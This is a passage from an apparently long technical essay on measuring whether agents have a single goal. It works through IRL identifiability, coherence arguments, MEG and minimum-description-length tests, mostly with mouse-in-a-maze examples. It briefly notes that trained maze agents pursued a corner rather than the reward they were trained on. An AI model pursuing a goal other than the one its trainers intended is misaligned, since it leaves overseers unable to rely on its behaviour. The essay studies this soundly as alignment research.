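The prediction can be even more extreme, coming arbitrarily close to 1 if the mouse likes cheese enough and dislikes yellow. Observing a thousand more rooms with the cheese in the yellow corner would not narrow the range of possible predictions. Making cheese the only target variable would remove the other rows from the table, but only by assuming that the mouse doesn't care about yellow.

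### Choosing environments that separate goals

An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing the rooms more carefully. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how to do this for an agent that always acts optimally. It distinguishes two reasons why an observer might fail to find the reward. Some reward functions differ only in their units or by a constant, which never affects behaviour. Others lead to the same behaviour only in the environments tested so far, and further experiments can tell them apart.

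One example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on a shortest route. Its behaviour in a maze with different walls can show that it also values y. Another maze can show how much it values y, for instance if the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, Amin and Singh's method finds the reward with remarkably few experiments:

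1. Sort the states into pairs and let the agent choose between the two states in each pair. Keep the preferred state from each pair and repeat until only the best state remains. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states.
3. If the agent takes the gamble, make the odds worse next time, and if it stays, make them better. The odds at which it is indifferent give the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

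One environment can test the agent's preferences in all states at once, and each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty about the utility function. The number of experiments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 10 states and a permitted error of 0.01, about 15 experiments are enough.

This method finds a goal efficiently but is a poor test of whether an agent has one. None of its questions can produce an answer that contradicts an earlier one, so it would produce a neat list of rewards even for an agent that behaved differently in every environment. An experimenter measuring unification needs some redundancy, such as asking about the same two outcomes in different environments and checking that the answers agree.

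Few experimenters can freely choose where each action leads. For those with a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. They prove that the number of experiments this needs is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible strategy's. In their simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. Even the best of many fits to behaviour in a single environment got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

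Sometimes an observer can't choose the environments. Amin and colleagues show that the observer then has no guarantee of finding the reward, since the same task might keep recurring. They also prove a limit on how often the observer makes a serious mistake, which means proposing a policy that falls short of the observed person's own by more than ε. If the reward has d unknown components, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), however long the series of tasks and whoever chooses them. The proof assumes that part of the reward stays the same in every task and that the person acts optimally. If the observer made more mistakes than the limit allows, at least one of these assumptions would be false, which would be evidence against a single goal.

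Each choice by Amin and Singh's perfectly rational agent reveals less than a choice by a soft-optimal agent. If a perfectly rational mouse always takes cheese over water, an observer can't tell how strongly it prefers cheese. Even a utility function that assigns the same number to everything fits this behaviour, because a perfectly rational agent with no preferences may behave in any way. If the mouse occasionally takes the water instead, an observer using the soft-optimal model can rule out indifference and, for a given β, infer how strongly the mouse prefers cheese. But this works only if the mouse makes mistakes in the way the model assumes.

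### Goals and decision procedures

All the results so far assume a fixed rule that connects the agent's goal to its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy a planner, and they prove that any reward function can account for any policy if the observer is free to choose the planner.

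Anything the mouse does is compatible with every reward function, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and does exactly that. Other combinations of planner and reward function look less artificial. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may like cheese and be good at getting what it likes, or it may hate cheese and always do what it hates most. It may also be completely short-sighted and receive a small reward for each action it takes.

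Observing more environments doesn't necessarily reveal the utility function. The perverse mouse that hates cheese goes to the cheese in every room, just like the competent mouse that likes it. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, but anyone who wants to help the mouse needs to know which is right to decide whether to give it cheese or take the cheese away. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that if an observer can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy they adopt, some reward function makes their loss at least half the worst possible loss.

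Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such pair determines the policy, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy alone. The planner that ignores the reward is about as short as this limit allows, because describing it takes only the policy and a brief instruction to follow it. A realistic account of a person's preferences and biases contains more information than the behaviour alone, so it is longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as with the perverse mouse, adds very little length.

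Observing behaviour in many environments favours a goal over a literal list of habits, because a list for a thousand rooms is long and "get the cheese" is short. However, if "get the cheese" generates the behaviour in all thousand rooms, it is also a short description of the policy, so a planner that ignores the reward can use it. The goal is then in the planner instead of the reward, and the predictions still depend on it. An observer who wants to know whether one goal explains the behaviour can reasonably conclude that it does. The behaviour still doesn't show what is good for the agent, since the official reward could be anything.

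The argument also has a technical limit, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. A program's length depends on the programming language, and a sufficiently contrived language could make the realistic explanation the shortest one. They therefore state their result only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

Their answer is that observers need normative assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake, because observers can't learn this from behaviour alone. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Other researchers restrict the possible planners. Evans and colleagues, for example, model particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and infer a person's preferences and biases together. This can work well if the list of biases is right. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy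 has conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined goals, in which case the ambiguity would mainly affect less capable agents.

Observers can also learn the planner from cases where they already know the reward. This may be easier for artificial agents than for people, since researchers can train an agent on a reward of their choice. But the maze agents that went to the corner instead of the cheese show that an agent doesn't always pursue the reward it was trained on, so observers still need to check which reward the agent is pursuing.

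The unification score avoids most of the ambiguity by assuming one planner, the soft-optimal one. A single goal could explain Y's behaviour if the planner pursued that goal in red rooms and did the opposite in blue rooms, but the score excludes such a planner because β can't change sign between rooms. This rule is sensible, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and no further observation of Y would prove it.

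### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Fixing the planner risks choosing the wrong one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very slight error in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their analysis covers the models that IRL researchers use most, including perfect optimality and maximum causal entropy. They had already noted in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the standard models are wrong in most applications.

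Cao and colleagues' formula suggests one way this can happen. The inferred reward depends on the logarithm of each action's probability, which is very sensitive to small changes when the probability is low. Suppose a mouse enters a dark corridor once in a thousand trials, but an observer with a slightly wrong model of its mistakes treats this as once in ten thousand. The two policies are almost indistinguishable, but with β = 1 the inferred reward for entering the corridor changes by 2.3, which is more than the difference between cheese and water for X.

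The unification score is less fragile than the inferred reward in cases like this, because it measures average predictive accuracy and rare actions contribute little to the average, but it can still be affected. For example, suppose a mouse likes cheese best, then crumbs, then nothing. It takes the best available option 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. In a room with all three options, it gets cheese 80% of the time, crumbs 10% and nothing 10%. In a room with only crumbs and nothing, it takes the crumbs 80% of the time.

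This mouse has the same goal and makes the same kind of mistake in both rooms. But a soft-optimal model fitted to the first room implies that the mouse doesn't care whether it gets crumbs or nothing, while one fitted to the second implies a clear preference for crumbs. No shared utility function can fit both rooms as well as the separate ones do, so the unification score is 0.95 instead of 1. Letting β differ between rooms can bring the score arbitrarily close to 1, but only by treating the mouse as nearly indifferent to crumbs and enormously more competent in the second room. Misspecification won't always lower the score, since a poor model worsens the separate fit as well as the shared one.

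Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper describes reducing the problem either by adding detail to the model of behaviour by hand or by learning the model from data. A simple check on the unification score is to repeat the calculation with another plausible model, such as one in which the agent picks at random a fixed share of the time. If the score falls sharply under one model and not the other, the observer has learned more about the agent's mistakes than about its goals. The problem affects Rolland and colleagues' theorems less, because they hold for a broad family of models in which entropy is only one way of spreading out the agent's choices.

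Kim and colleagues specify only the most reward each demonstrator can lose, so they don't have to assume a particular pattern of mistakes. Their method also keeps the whole set of compatible reward functions, called the feasible set, instead of a single best fit.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and that it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions that no earlier demonstrator tried and its declared loss is small enough. For example, if the existing demonstrators cover 20 combinations of state and action, and the new one spends 10% of its time on other combinations, a declared loss below 0.005 is sufficient. Under suitable conditions, the set can come close to the one that an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. They also construct cases where a maximum entropy estimate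 remains wrong by a fixed amount even though the feasible set is almost exactly right.

The approach can be adapted to compare X and Y by treating the red and blue rooms as two demonstrators in one environment. Suppose cheese and water have non-negative utilities that sum to 1, and the observer sets a maximum loss of 0.2 in each room. For X, the utility of cheese can exceed that of water by any amount up to 1, while the utility of water can exceed that of cheese by at most 0.25. For Y, the two utilities can differ by at most 0.25, because a larger difference in either direction would push its loss in one of the rooms above 0.2.

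The set for Y isn't empty, since indifference between cheese and water is compatible with anything a mouse might do. Kim and colleagues identify this as a general problem: feasible sets always contain reward functions that fit everything because they don't favour any behaviour over another. An observer looking for a shared goal should therefore check whether a utility function with a strong preference remains in the set, not just whether the set is non-empty. With a declared limit of 0.8 in each room, however, every utility function would be feasible for both mice, so the two would look the same.

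## Utility functions that fit any behaviour

A unification score means little unless the observer limits what the utility function may depend on. Without limits, the observer can always find a single utility function that fits whatever an agent does, across any number of environments.

### Every behaviour maximises something

AI safety researchers know this objection mainly from Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), which responds to an argument about very capable AI systems. An agent that breaks the rules of expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. A very capable agent would presumably have fixed any such mistake that people could notice, so to people it would look like an expected utility maximiser. Shah accepts this but denies that the agent must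 therefore be goal-directed, because any agent can look like an expected utility maximiser.

The proof is a short construction. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is the next action, let

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent's policy takes } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent earns 1 at every step under a utility function built from its own policy, and any other behaviour earns less. For example, a mouse that turns left, left and right at three junctions scores 3, wherever the cheese is.

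An observer who has only a record of an agent's behaviour can construct a utility function that fits it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the agent could have a utility function that rates the history that occurred above every other history.

This seems to leave expected utility theory with no content. Shah explains that most of the theory's axioms concern choices between gambles. If an observer sees only which history an agent brings about, the only remaining requirement is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Ranking the chosen history first never violates this requirement.

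### Goals about states and goals about histories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo largely agrees with Shah but asks whether a narrower kind of utility function would avoid the problem. One example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up back at the start and $150 poorer.

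A round trip makes sense if utility can depend on the whole history, because the traveller may enjoy round trips. AI Impacts makes a similar point about airlines, whose customers don't feel cheated when they pay for flights that bring them home. The trip looks like a mistake if utility can depend only on the current state and the traveller could have stayed put.

Utility functions over states do rule out some behaviour, but Ngo argues that they rule out too much. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may hold no record of who read the book earlier, so you can't always tell from that state whether the author has succeeded. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played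 the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly also care about more than the state they end up in.

The restriction to states is also easy to evade. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking this is a new state, and a utility function that treats it as one can justify the trip. People ignore such differences in everyday life, but no theorem requires an agent to do so. For example, we call someone inconsistent if they refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, even though they now remember refusing the first.

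Ngo concludes that states are useful for judging consistency only after someone has grouped them by the features people consider important, and prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly subjective. Ngo later lost confidence in the post's two definitions of consistency but stood by its general argument.

Ngo also remarks that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. This matters for the unification score because it means we have to observe an agent to find out whether it has one goal in every environment. Ngo adds that getting one outcome can change how much an agent values the others, as when a lottery winner loses interest in small prizes. The coloured-room experiment may have this problem. All the red trials came before the blue ones, so Y may simply have been thirsty after weeks of cheese. Mixing red and blue trials at random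 would test that.

### The same problem in MEG

MEG has this weakness when the target variables include the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the class of utility functions is also rich enough, every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) gets the maximum score. The mouse that always goes left has a MEG of zero for cheese but 0.69 for its own direction. A mouse that makes an arbitrary fixed sequence of turns at ten junctions scores 6.9, the same as one that follows the only route to the cheese.

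Agents that act partly at random don't reach the maximum, but their scores become just as uninformative. If utility can depend freely on states and actions, an observer can reward each action by the logarithm of its probability, as in Cao and colleagues' formula. The soft-optimal model then reproduces the agent's policy exactly, and MEG for each decision is

$$\log|A|-H(\pi)$$

where H(π) is the policy's average entropy. For X this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, the same as its score for cheese. The difference is that the formula doesn't mention cheese or any other outcome. It measures how predictable the agent is, so a mouse with a regular twitch would score as high as one that never misses its cheese.

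For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would get the maximum score even if its replies were nonsense.

### When the environment is part of the goal

Comparing environments doesn't rule out utility functions that fit any behaviour if utility can depend on details such as wall colour. A function built from a mouse's habits in the red room shouldn't fit its habits in the blue one, but "cheese in red rooms, water in blue ones" fits both. Every agent then has a unification score of 1.

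Banning colour from the target variables is not enough, because other variables can give the room away. Suppose the cheese was on the left in the red room and on the right in the blue one. Then Y, which usually took cheese in red and water in blue, went left 80% of the time in both. The unification scores, with a single β, depend on what the utility function can take into account:

| Target variables | X | Y |
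|---|---|---|
| What the mouse gets | 1 | 0 |
| Which side it goes to | 0 | 1 |
| What it gets and which side | 1 | 1 |
| What it gets and wall colour | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows give opposite results, and each is reasonable given its variable, since X consistently goes for cheese and Y consistently goes left. In the third row, item and side together leak the room's identity without mentioning colour, because cheese is on the left only in the red room and on the right only in the blue one.

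Here the experimenter can keep the cheese's side from indicating the room by putting the cheese on each side equally often in both rooms. If Y still takes mostly cheese in red and mostly water in blue, a function of item and side can no longer explain the difference, so Y's score returns to 0 while X's stays at 1.

A similar problem would arise if someone extended the CliffWorld experiments, which gave each square its own utility, to several grids. If every grid's squares counted as new states, the grids would share no utilities, and any agent would score 1. If squares with the same coordinates counted as the same state, an agent that followed the goal to a new place would appear to have changed its preferences.

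Forbidding anything that could identify the environment would rule out sensible goals, which often depend on circumstances. Suppose the red room is cool and the blue room is hot, and the mouse needs food in the cold and water in the heat to stay comfortable. Y then pursues comfort in both rooms, while X pursues it only in the red one. With comfort as the target variable, Y scores 1 and X scores 0, and the utility function doesn't refer to the room. The observer can check this explanation independently, because Y's choices don't affect which item makes a mouse comfortable at a given temperature.

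Instructions are harder to handle because the target variables have to include them. But if the observer can decide afterwards what each signal meant, they can say that a red wall meant "fetch cheese" and a blue wall meant "fetch water", and Y then counts as a perfectly obedient mouse.

One solution is to write down what each signal means before looking at the behaviour, and use "followed the signal" as the only target variable. With ten rooms and two items, there are 1,024 possible sets of instructions. An observer who picks a set after seeing the behaviour can match any mouse that has a favourite item in each room, but a set written in advance has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a mouse whose favourites are arbitrary. This method suits instructions in English, which have a meaning before any agent responds to them. It would miss an agent that had learned to obey a signal nobody knew about,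 because the agent would seem to have a separate habit in each room.

### Restricting what the utility can depend on

MacDermott and colleagues' remedy is to measure goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the agent's actions, such as the states of an MDP. Suppose three rooms form a ring, and a mouse starts in one at random and always runs clockwise, making a round trip like that of Ngo's traveller. MEG is 0.69 per move when the target variable is the mouse's moves, but zero when it is the room, because the mouse spends a third of its time in each room, as it would if it wandered at random. No assignment of fixed utilities to the rooms predicts which way it runs.

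This is the right result if the running is a tic, but a night watchman who walks the same circuit has a goal, which is to leave no room unchecked for long. Utilities for rooms alone give him a score of zero too, because whether he is achieving his goal depends on where he has been. If the state also includes the time since he last visited each room, "go to the room left unvisited the longest" predicts every move after the first. However, if an observer adds enough history to the state, some utility function will fit any behaviour, as in Shah's construction.

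Leaving out actions also excludes goals about actions themselves, such as dancing or never telling a lie. It may also exclude very little if the environment records what the agent does. For example, if the floor of the maze is sandy, the paw prints are part of the state, and a utility function over paw prints can reward any route.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a stricter rule, under which only the final state has value. The post notes that its theorem depends on this rule. If the observer could also choose rewards for earlier steps, any policy would be optimal, because each reward could be large enough to outweigh everything after it. The rule suits a mouse that crosses a maze to reach something at the far end, but not the watchman, whose success depends on the whole night.

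Vanessa Kosoy's remedy is to allow only "instrumental reward functions", which depend on how the environment would respond to whatever the agent might do next. Two histories must receive the same reward if the environment would respond to any future actions in the same way after either one. The agent must therefore be pursuing something in its environment, and can't be rewarded simply for acting as it does.

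The rule excludes Shah's function whenever the agent's actions have no lasting effect. A mouse that twitches and returns to its starting position hasn't changed what can happen next, so the twitch can't earn a reward. A utility function can still reward eating cheese, because the cheese is then no longer there to find. The rule also has a clearer rationale than a ban on certain variables, because the observer doesn't have to decide case by case what counts as an action.

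But it gives the wrong answer for Ngo's author. Two worlds with identical records and memories have the same future, even if someone read the book every year in only one of them. The author cares about that difference, but an instrumental reward function can't reflect it. Paw prints remain a loophole because they affect what the mouse will see later.

Kosoy's rule doesn't solve the problem of environment labels either. It still allows the utility function "cheese in red rooms, water in blue ones", because the walls stay red or blue whatever the mouse does and their colour affects what it will see next. The rule deals with utilities that reward the behaviour itself, so an observer comparing environments would still have to exclude the labels or fix their meaning in advance.

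All these remedies restrict the variables that a utility function can use. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies to Shah with a different approach, which allows any function but penalises complexity.

### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any choice of variables would make the score objective. They begin with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is following an optimal policy. They conclude that, without further qualification, the definition behind MEG makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

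MEG gives such a mouse a score of zero, as it does whenever the agent can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the empty grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is correct, but it isn't a problem for a measure of evidence, because an empty grid provides no evidence about whether the mouse likes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a lack of evidence may not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The empty grid doesn't distort the unification score either, because it adds nothing to the shared fit or the separate fit.

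A mouse that doesn't know the cheese is missing may still search for it, and an observer can capture this by also scoring trials that have cheese. Suppose that of two closed boxes, the right one is always empty and the left one holds cheese in half the trials. The mouse always opens the left box. MEG is zero if the observer scores only the trials without cheese, but 0.69 over all the trials, because opening the left box is the only way to get cheese and the mouse can't tell in advance which trials have none.

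In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. They argue that the verdict depends on how the observer formalises the situation, because a model could represent the two directions as leading to different states with the same utility. The choice of model makes no difference for a given utility function. The mouse can't affect its utility, so MEG is zero however many states the model distinguishes. Their point holds when the utility function is unknown, because a mouse that always approached from the left would score 0.69 if the target variable were the direction of approach.

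### How fine a goal is

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is more serious. They ask how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. Choosing the description with the higher MEG score doesn't settle this, because the margin determines who won, and so by the pseudo-terminal goals theorem the finer description always scores at least as high.

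Whether an agent looks unified can also depend on the granularity of the target variable. Suppose the red room offers cheddar or water, the blue room offers brie or water, and a mouse takes the cheddar 80% of the time and the brie 20% of the time. The mouse's unification score is 0 if the target variable is whether it gets cheese, but 1 if the target variable is the kind of food, because a single utility function that ranks cheddar above water and water above brie fits both rooms.

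In these two rooms, the finer utility function works the same way mathematically as the trick with wall colour, but it also predicts what the mouse will do in a room it has never seen. Cheddar is four times as likely as water, and water four times as likely as brie, so in a room with both cheeses the mouse should take the cheddar 16 times out of 17. "Cheese in red rooms, water in blue ones" predicts nothing about a green room. An observer can therefore justify a finer description by offering old outcomes in new combinations. This won't always be possible. If the mouse always eats the only piece of cheese, no one can tell whether it wanted that piece or would have accepted another.

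Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice after the same cheese raises a difficulty besides computation. MacDermott and colleagues' causal models can't contain loops, so they can't represent two decisions that each depend on the other. Game theory can represent them, but the observer then has to make assumptions, such as whether the mice are competing or cooperating. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing a rival or may just have a poor sense of smell.

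Bluffing could make an agent with one goal seem to have conflicting goals. A mouse might head for the cheese when it is alone and away from it when a rival is watching. If the target variable is the mouse's first move, it seems to have two opposite habits. One goal may explain both if the target variable is instead who gets the cheese and the observer knows how the rival responds.

### Whether the score can be objective

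Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, partly from these cases, that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. They also argue that several goal-based interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will find it.

That last claim is too strong. A mouse that chooses at random has a true score of zero for every utility function, and the mouse that runs round the ring scores zero for any utility function over rooms. The claim holds for any predictable agent if the utility function can depend on the agent's actions. The rest of the conclusion is harder to dispute. X and Y can each score 0 or 1 depending on whether the observer looks at food or at direction, and the behaviour doesn't determine which variable to use.

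MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the network might reveal which variables matter, though they consider this research to be at an early stage. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against reverse-engineering in general, since the classifiers were given only the raw weights and not what the networks computed when run.

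In practice, the two sides disagree less than the word "objective" implies. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues already list the choice of variables as a limitation. An observer can satisfy both sides by choosing the target variables before seeing the data, explaining the choice, and reporting how the score changes under reasonable alternatives.

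Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to simulate many agents interacting in realistic surroundings and watch for features such as persistence, without ascribing goals to the agents. This would show behaviour that single-agent models leave out. But an agent always persists in something, so whoever runs the simulation would still have to decide whether a mouse that keeps going left is persisting or hasn't noticed that the cheese has moved.

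## Counting the length of the description

An observer can penalise utility functions for their length instead of banning the ones that fit any behaviour. A function that rewards a mouse for every turn it happened to make has to list all the turns, so it is as long as a description of the behaviour itself, whereas "Get the cheese" is three words long however many turns the mouse makes.

### Goals as short descriptions

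The AI alignment researcher Michele Campolo makes this argument about agents that find their way out of mazes. A lookup table can describe such an agent by listing its move in every square. With four possible moves, each entry takes 2 bits, so the table takes 200 bits for a maze of 100 squares and 20,000 bits for one of 10,000. Another description is that the agent has learned to maximise a reward that is 1 at the exit and slightly negative everywhere else. For someone who already has a map of the maze, this description only has to explain how to recognise the exit, which takes no more bits in the large maze than in the small one.

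Campolo measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Most lookup tables have no pattern, so they can't be produced by programs much shorter than the tables themselves. A reward function that assigns patternless values to the squares takes about as much space to write down as the table, and the agent has no recognisable goal.

One reader pointed out that "always choose action A" is also a very short description, although nobody would call that agent goal-directed. Campolo agreed, but thought one could still regard action A as a goal that the agent pursues badly, because it does nothing to keep itself able to take action A if something goes wrong. For example, a mouse that always turns left won't clear a blocked passage to keep turning left. A short description is therefore not enough to establish a goal, and an observer still has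 to change the environment and see whether the agent adapts.

### One utility function or two

The minimum description length (MDL) principle turns this idea into a test. Suppose an observer has to send a record of a mouse's choices to a colleague who knows the rooms but hasn't seen the mouse. In a two-part code, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines it, the message first states a model and then the data with the model's help. The observer picks the model that makes the whole message shortest:

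$$L(\text{data})=\min_\theta\left\{L(\theta)-\log Q_\theta(\text{data})\right\}$$

Here L(θ) is the length of the model, and Q_θ(data) is the probability the model assigns to the data. The second term is the negative log score, so each nat gained in log score shortens the message by one nat. A more detailed model must improve the log score by at least as many nats as it adds to L(θ), or the total message gets longer.

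In the coloured rooms, each utility function amounts to a forecast of how often the mouse takes the cheese, which is a single number. That number needs only limited precision, because a record of n choices determines a frequency only to within about 1/√n. About √n distinct values are therefore enough, and specifying one of them takes ln √n, or ½ ln n, nats, which is the standard description length for a parameter.

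Suppose Z, which takes the cheese 80% of the time in the red room and 60% in the blue one, makes N choices in each room. A shared forecast is based on 2N choices and costs ½ ln(2N). Two separate forecasts are based on N choices each and cost ln N together, which is ½ ln(N/2) more. In return, they fit Z's behaviour better by 0.024 nats per choice, or 0.048N nats in total:

| Choices per room (N) | Nats saved by separate fits | Extra nats to state them | Shorter description |
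|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.80 | One utility function |
| 27 | 1.30 | 1.30 | About equal |
| 50 | 2.42 | 1.61 | Two utility functions |
| 100 | 4.83 | 1.96 | Two utility functions |

One utility function gives the shorter description up to about N = 27, and two give the shorter one after that. Z behaves the same way throughout. The answer changes because the saving grows in proportion to the length of the record, while the extra cost grows only with its logarithm. (The table assumes that the record matches Z's true frequencies exactly. In a real record, chance can move the change a long way in either direction.)

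Two utility functions eventually become the shorter description for any mouse whose behaviour differs at all between the rooms. For a mouse that takes cheese 80% of the time in one room and 79% in the other, this happens after about 31,500 choices per room, even though its unification score is 0.9996. An observer can therefore use description length to judge whether the data justify distinguishing two goals, but not how different the goals are. Reporting only that two goals give a shorter description leaves out the more useful fact that the difference between them is tiny.

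Agents X and Y are easier to judge. X behaves identically in both rooms, so a second utility function never shortens the total description. With ten such rooms and ten choices in each, stating separate functions would take 9.2 more nats than stating a shared one, and they would shorten the description of the choices only by fitting chance patterns. Y reverses its preference, so separate functions save 0.39N nats in describing its choices and give a shorter total almost from the start.

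However, Y has an even shorter description. Its two preferences are equally strong, so the observer can state the strength once and add one bit, or 0.69 nats, to say that the favourite is water in the blue room. This description is shorter than two separate forecasts once there are more than eight choices per room. It uses the same "cheese in red rooms, water in blue ones" function that made every agent look unified. An observer using MDL can still use that function but must count the bits needed to state the colour rule. With ten rooms and an arbitrary favourite in each, the rule takes up to ten bits, whereas "get the cheese" is as short for ten rooms as for two.

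MDL can also help when an agent is more competent in some rooms than in others. If two rooms each offer three outcomes, fitting them separately takes four numbers, two per room. A shared utility function takes three numbers if the rationality parameter β differs between rooms, and two if β is the same. The observer can compare the lengths of all three descriptions instead of deciding in advance whether β may vary.

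The likelihood-ratio test from the earlier comparison requires a loss of about 1.9 nats, however long the record is. MDL requires a smaller loss for short records, but a larger one once there are more than 93 choices per room.

The number of choices per room at which separate descriptions become shorter than a pooled one also depends on the code. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) studies a code that first states how many times each outcome occurred, then identifies the actual sequence among those with the same counts. If Z makes 25 choices per room, this code takes 32.37 nats with the rooms pooled and 32.40 with the rooms separate. With 30 choices per room, it takes 38.57 and 38.44, so the switch happens at about 26 choices per room.

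*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a refined form of MDL that adds a term for complexity to a term for fit without stating the parameters separately. With the usual code of this kind, which minimises the worst-case excess length, the change for Z comes at about N = 37. None of these codes is wrong, and they give different results for Z only when the evidence is weak. At N = 50, two utility functions give the shorter description under all of them.

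### Agents and devices

We can use the same trade-off to decide whether to describe a system in terms of a goal at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device, which is a direct rule for turning inputs into outputs, with describing it as an agent, which optimises some function.

They illustrate the difference with examples from Dennett. Someone who describes a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. Describing the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. The goal description is simpler even if the network only reacts to the current position without searching ahead.

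To score the two descriptions, Orseau and colleagues average the predictions of all the devices they consider, and do the same for all the agents. In the general form of the method, a device whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. This is the prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, and it has the same effect as charging ℓ bits for the program. Utility functions can have weights of the same kind. The observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, and Bayes' rule then gives

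$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{data})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the averaged agents and averaged devices give to the observed actions. Taking −ln of each gives a description length in nats. If the agent description is shorter by 5 nats, the system is about 150 times as likely to be an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the experimenter chose the triangle's moves. The devices could react to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last action. This gives 24 situations and roughly 10¹⁴ possible sets of fixed responses. The agents each headed for one of the four balloons by the shortest route, with an unknown rate of mistakes. The description lengths were:

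| What the triangle did | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changed balloons partway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

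The agent description wins by more on the roundabout route than on the direct one, by 11.5 nats against 6.9. The triangle took many wrong turns, but this balloon was hard to reach, and no simple set of reactions would have taken it there. (For wall-following, the agent's reported final probability doesn't match the two lengths in the table, but both strongly favour a device.)

The result for the random walk is misleading. The method gives a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but it can only choose between two descriptions. Both are worse than guessing uniformly among the four moves, which would need only 138.6 nats for 100 steps. Adding the uniform baseline that MacDermott and colleagues use for MEG would make it clear that neither description explains the walk.

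The case where the triangle changed balloons comes closest to comparing shared and separate goals. With a single goal for the whole trip, the agent description takes 92.1 nats, which is longer than the device description. Allowing the agent to switch goals cuts it to 30.3. Switches become rarer over time under the model, and each one adds about ln(t + 1) + ln 4 nats at step t, or 4.4 nats at step 20, so one switch shortened the description by much more than it added. This shows that the method can detect a change of goal. It doesn't show whether any trained agent has one goal or several, because an experimenter controlled the triangle, which changed goals within a single environment.

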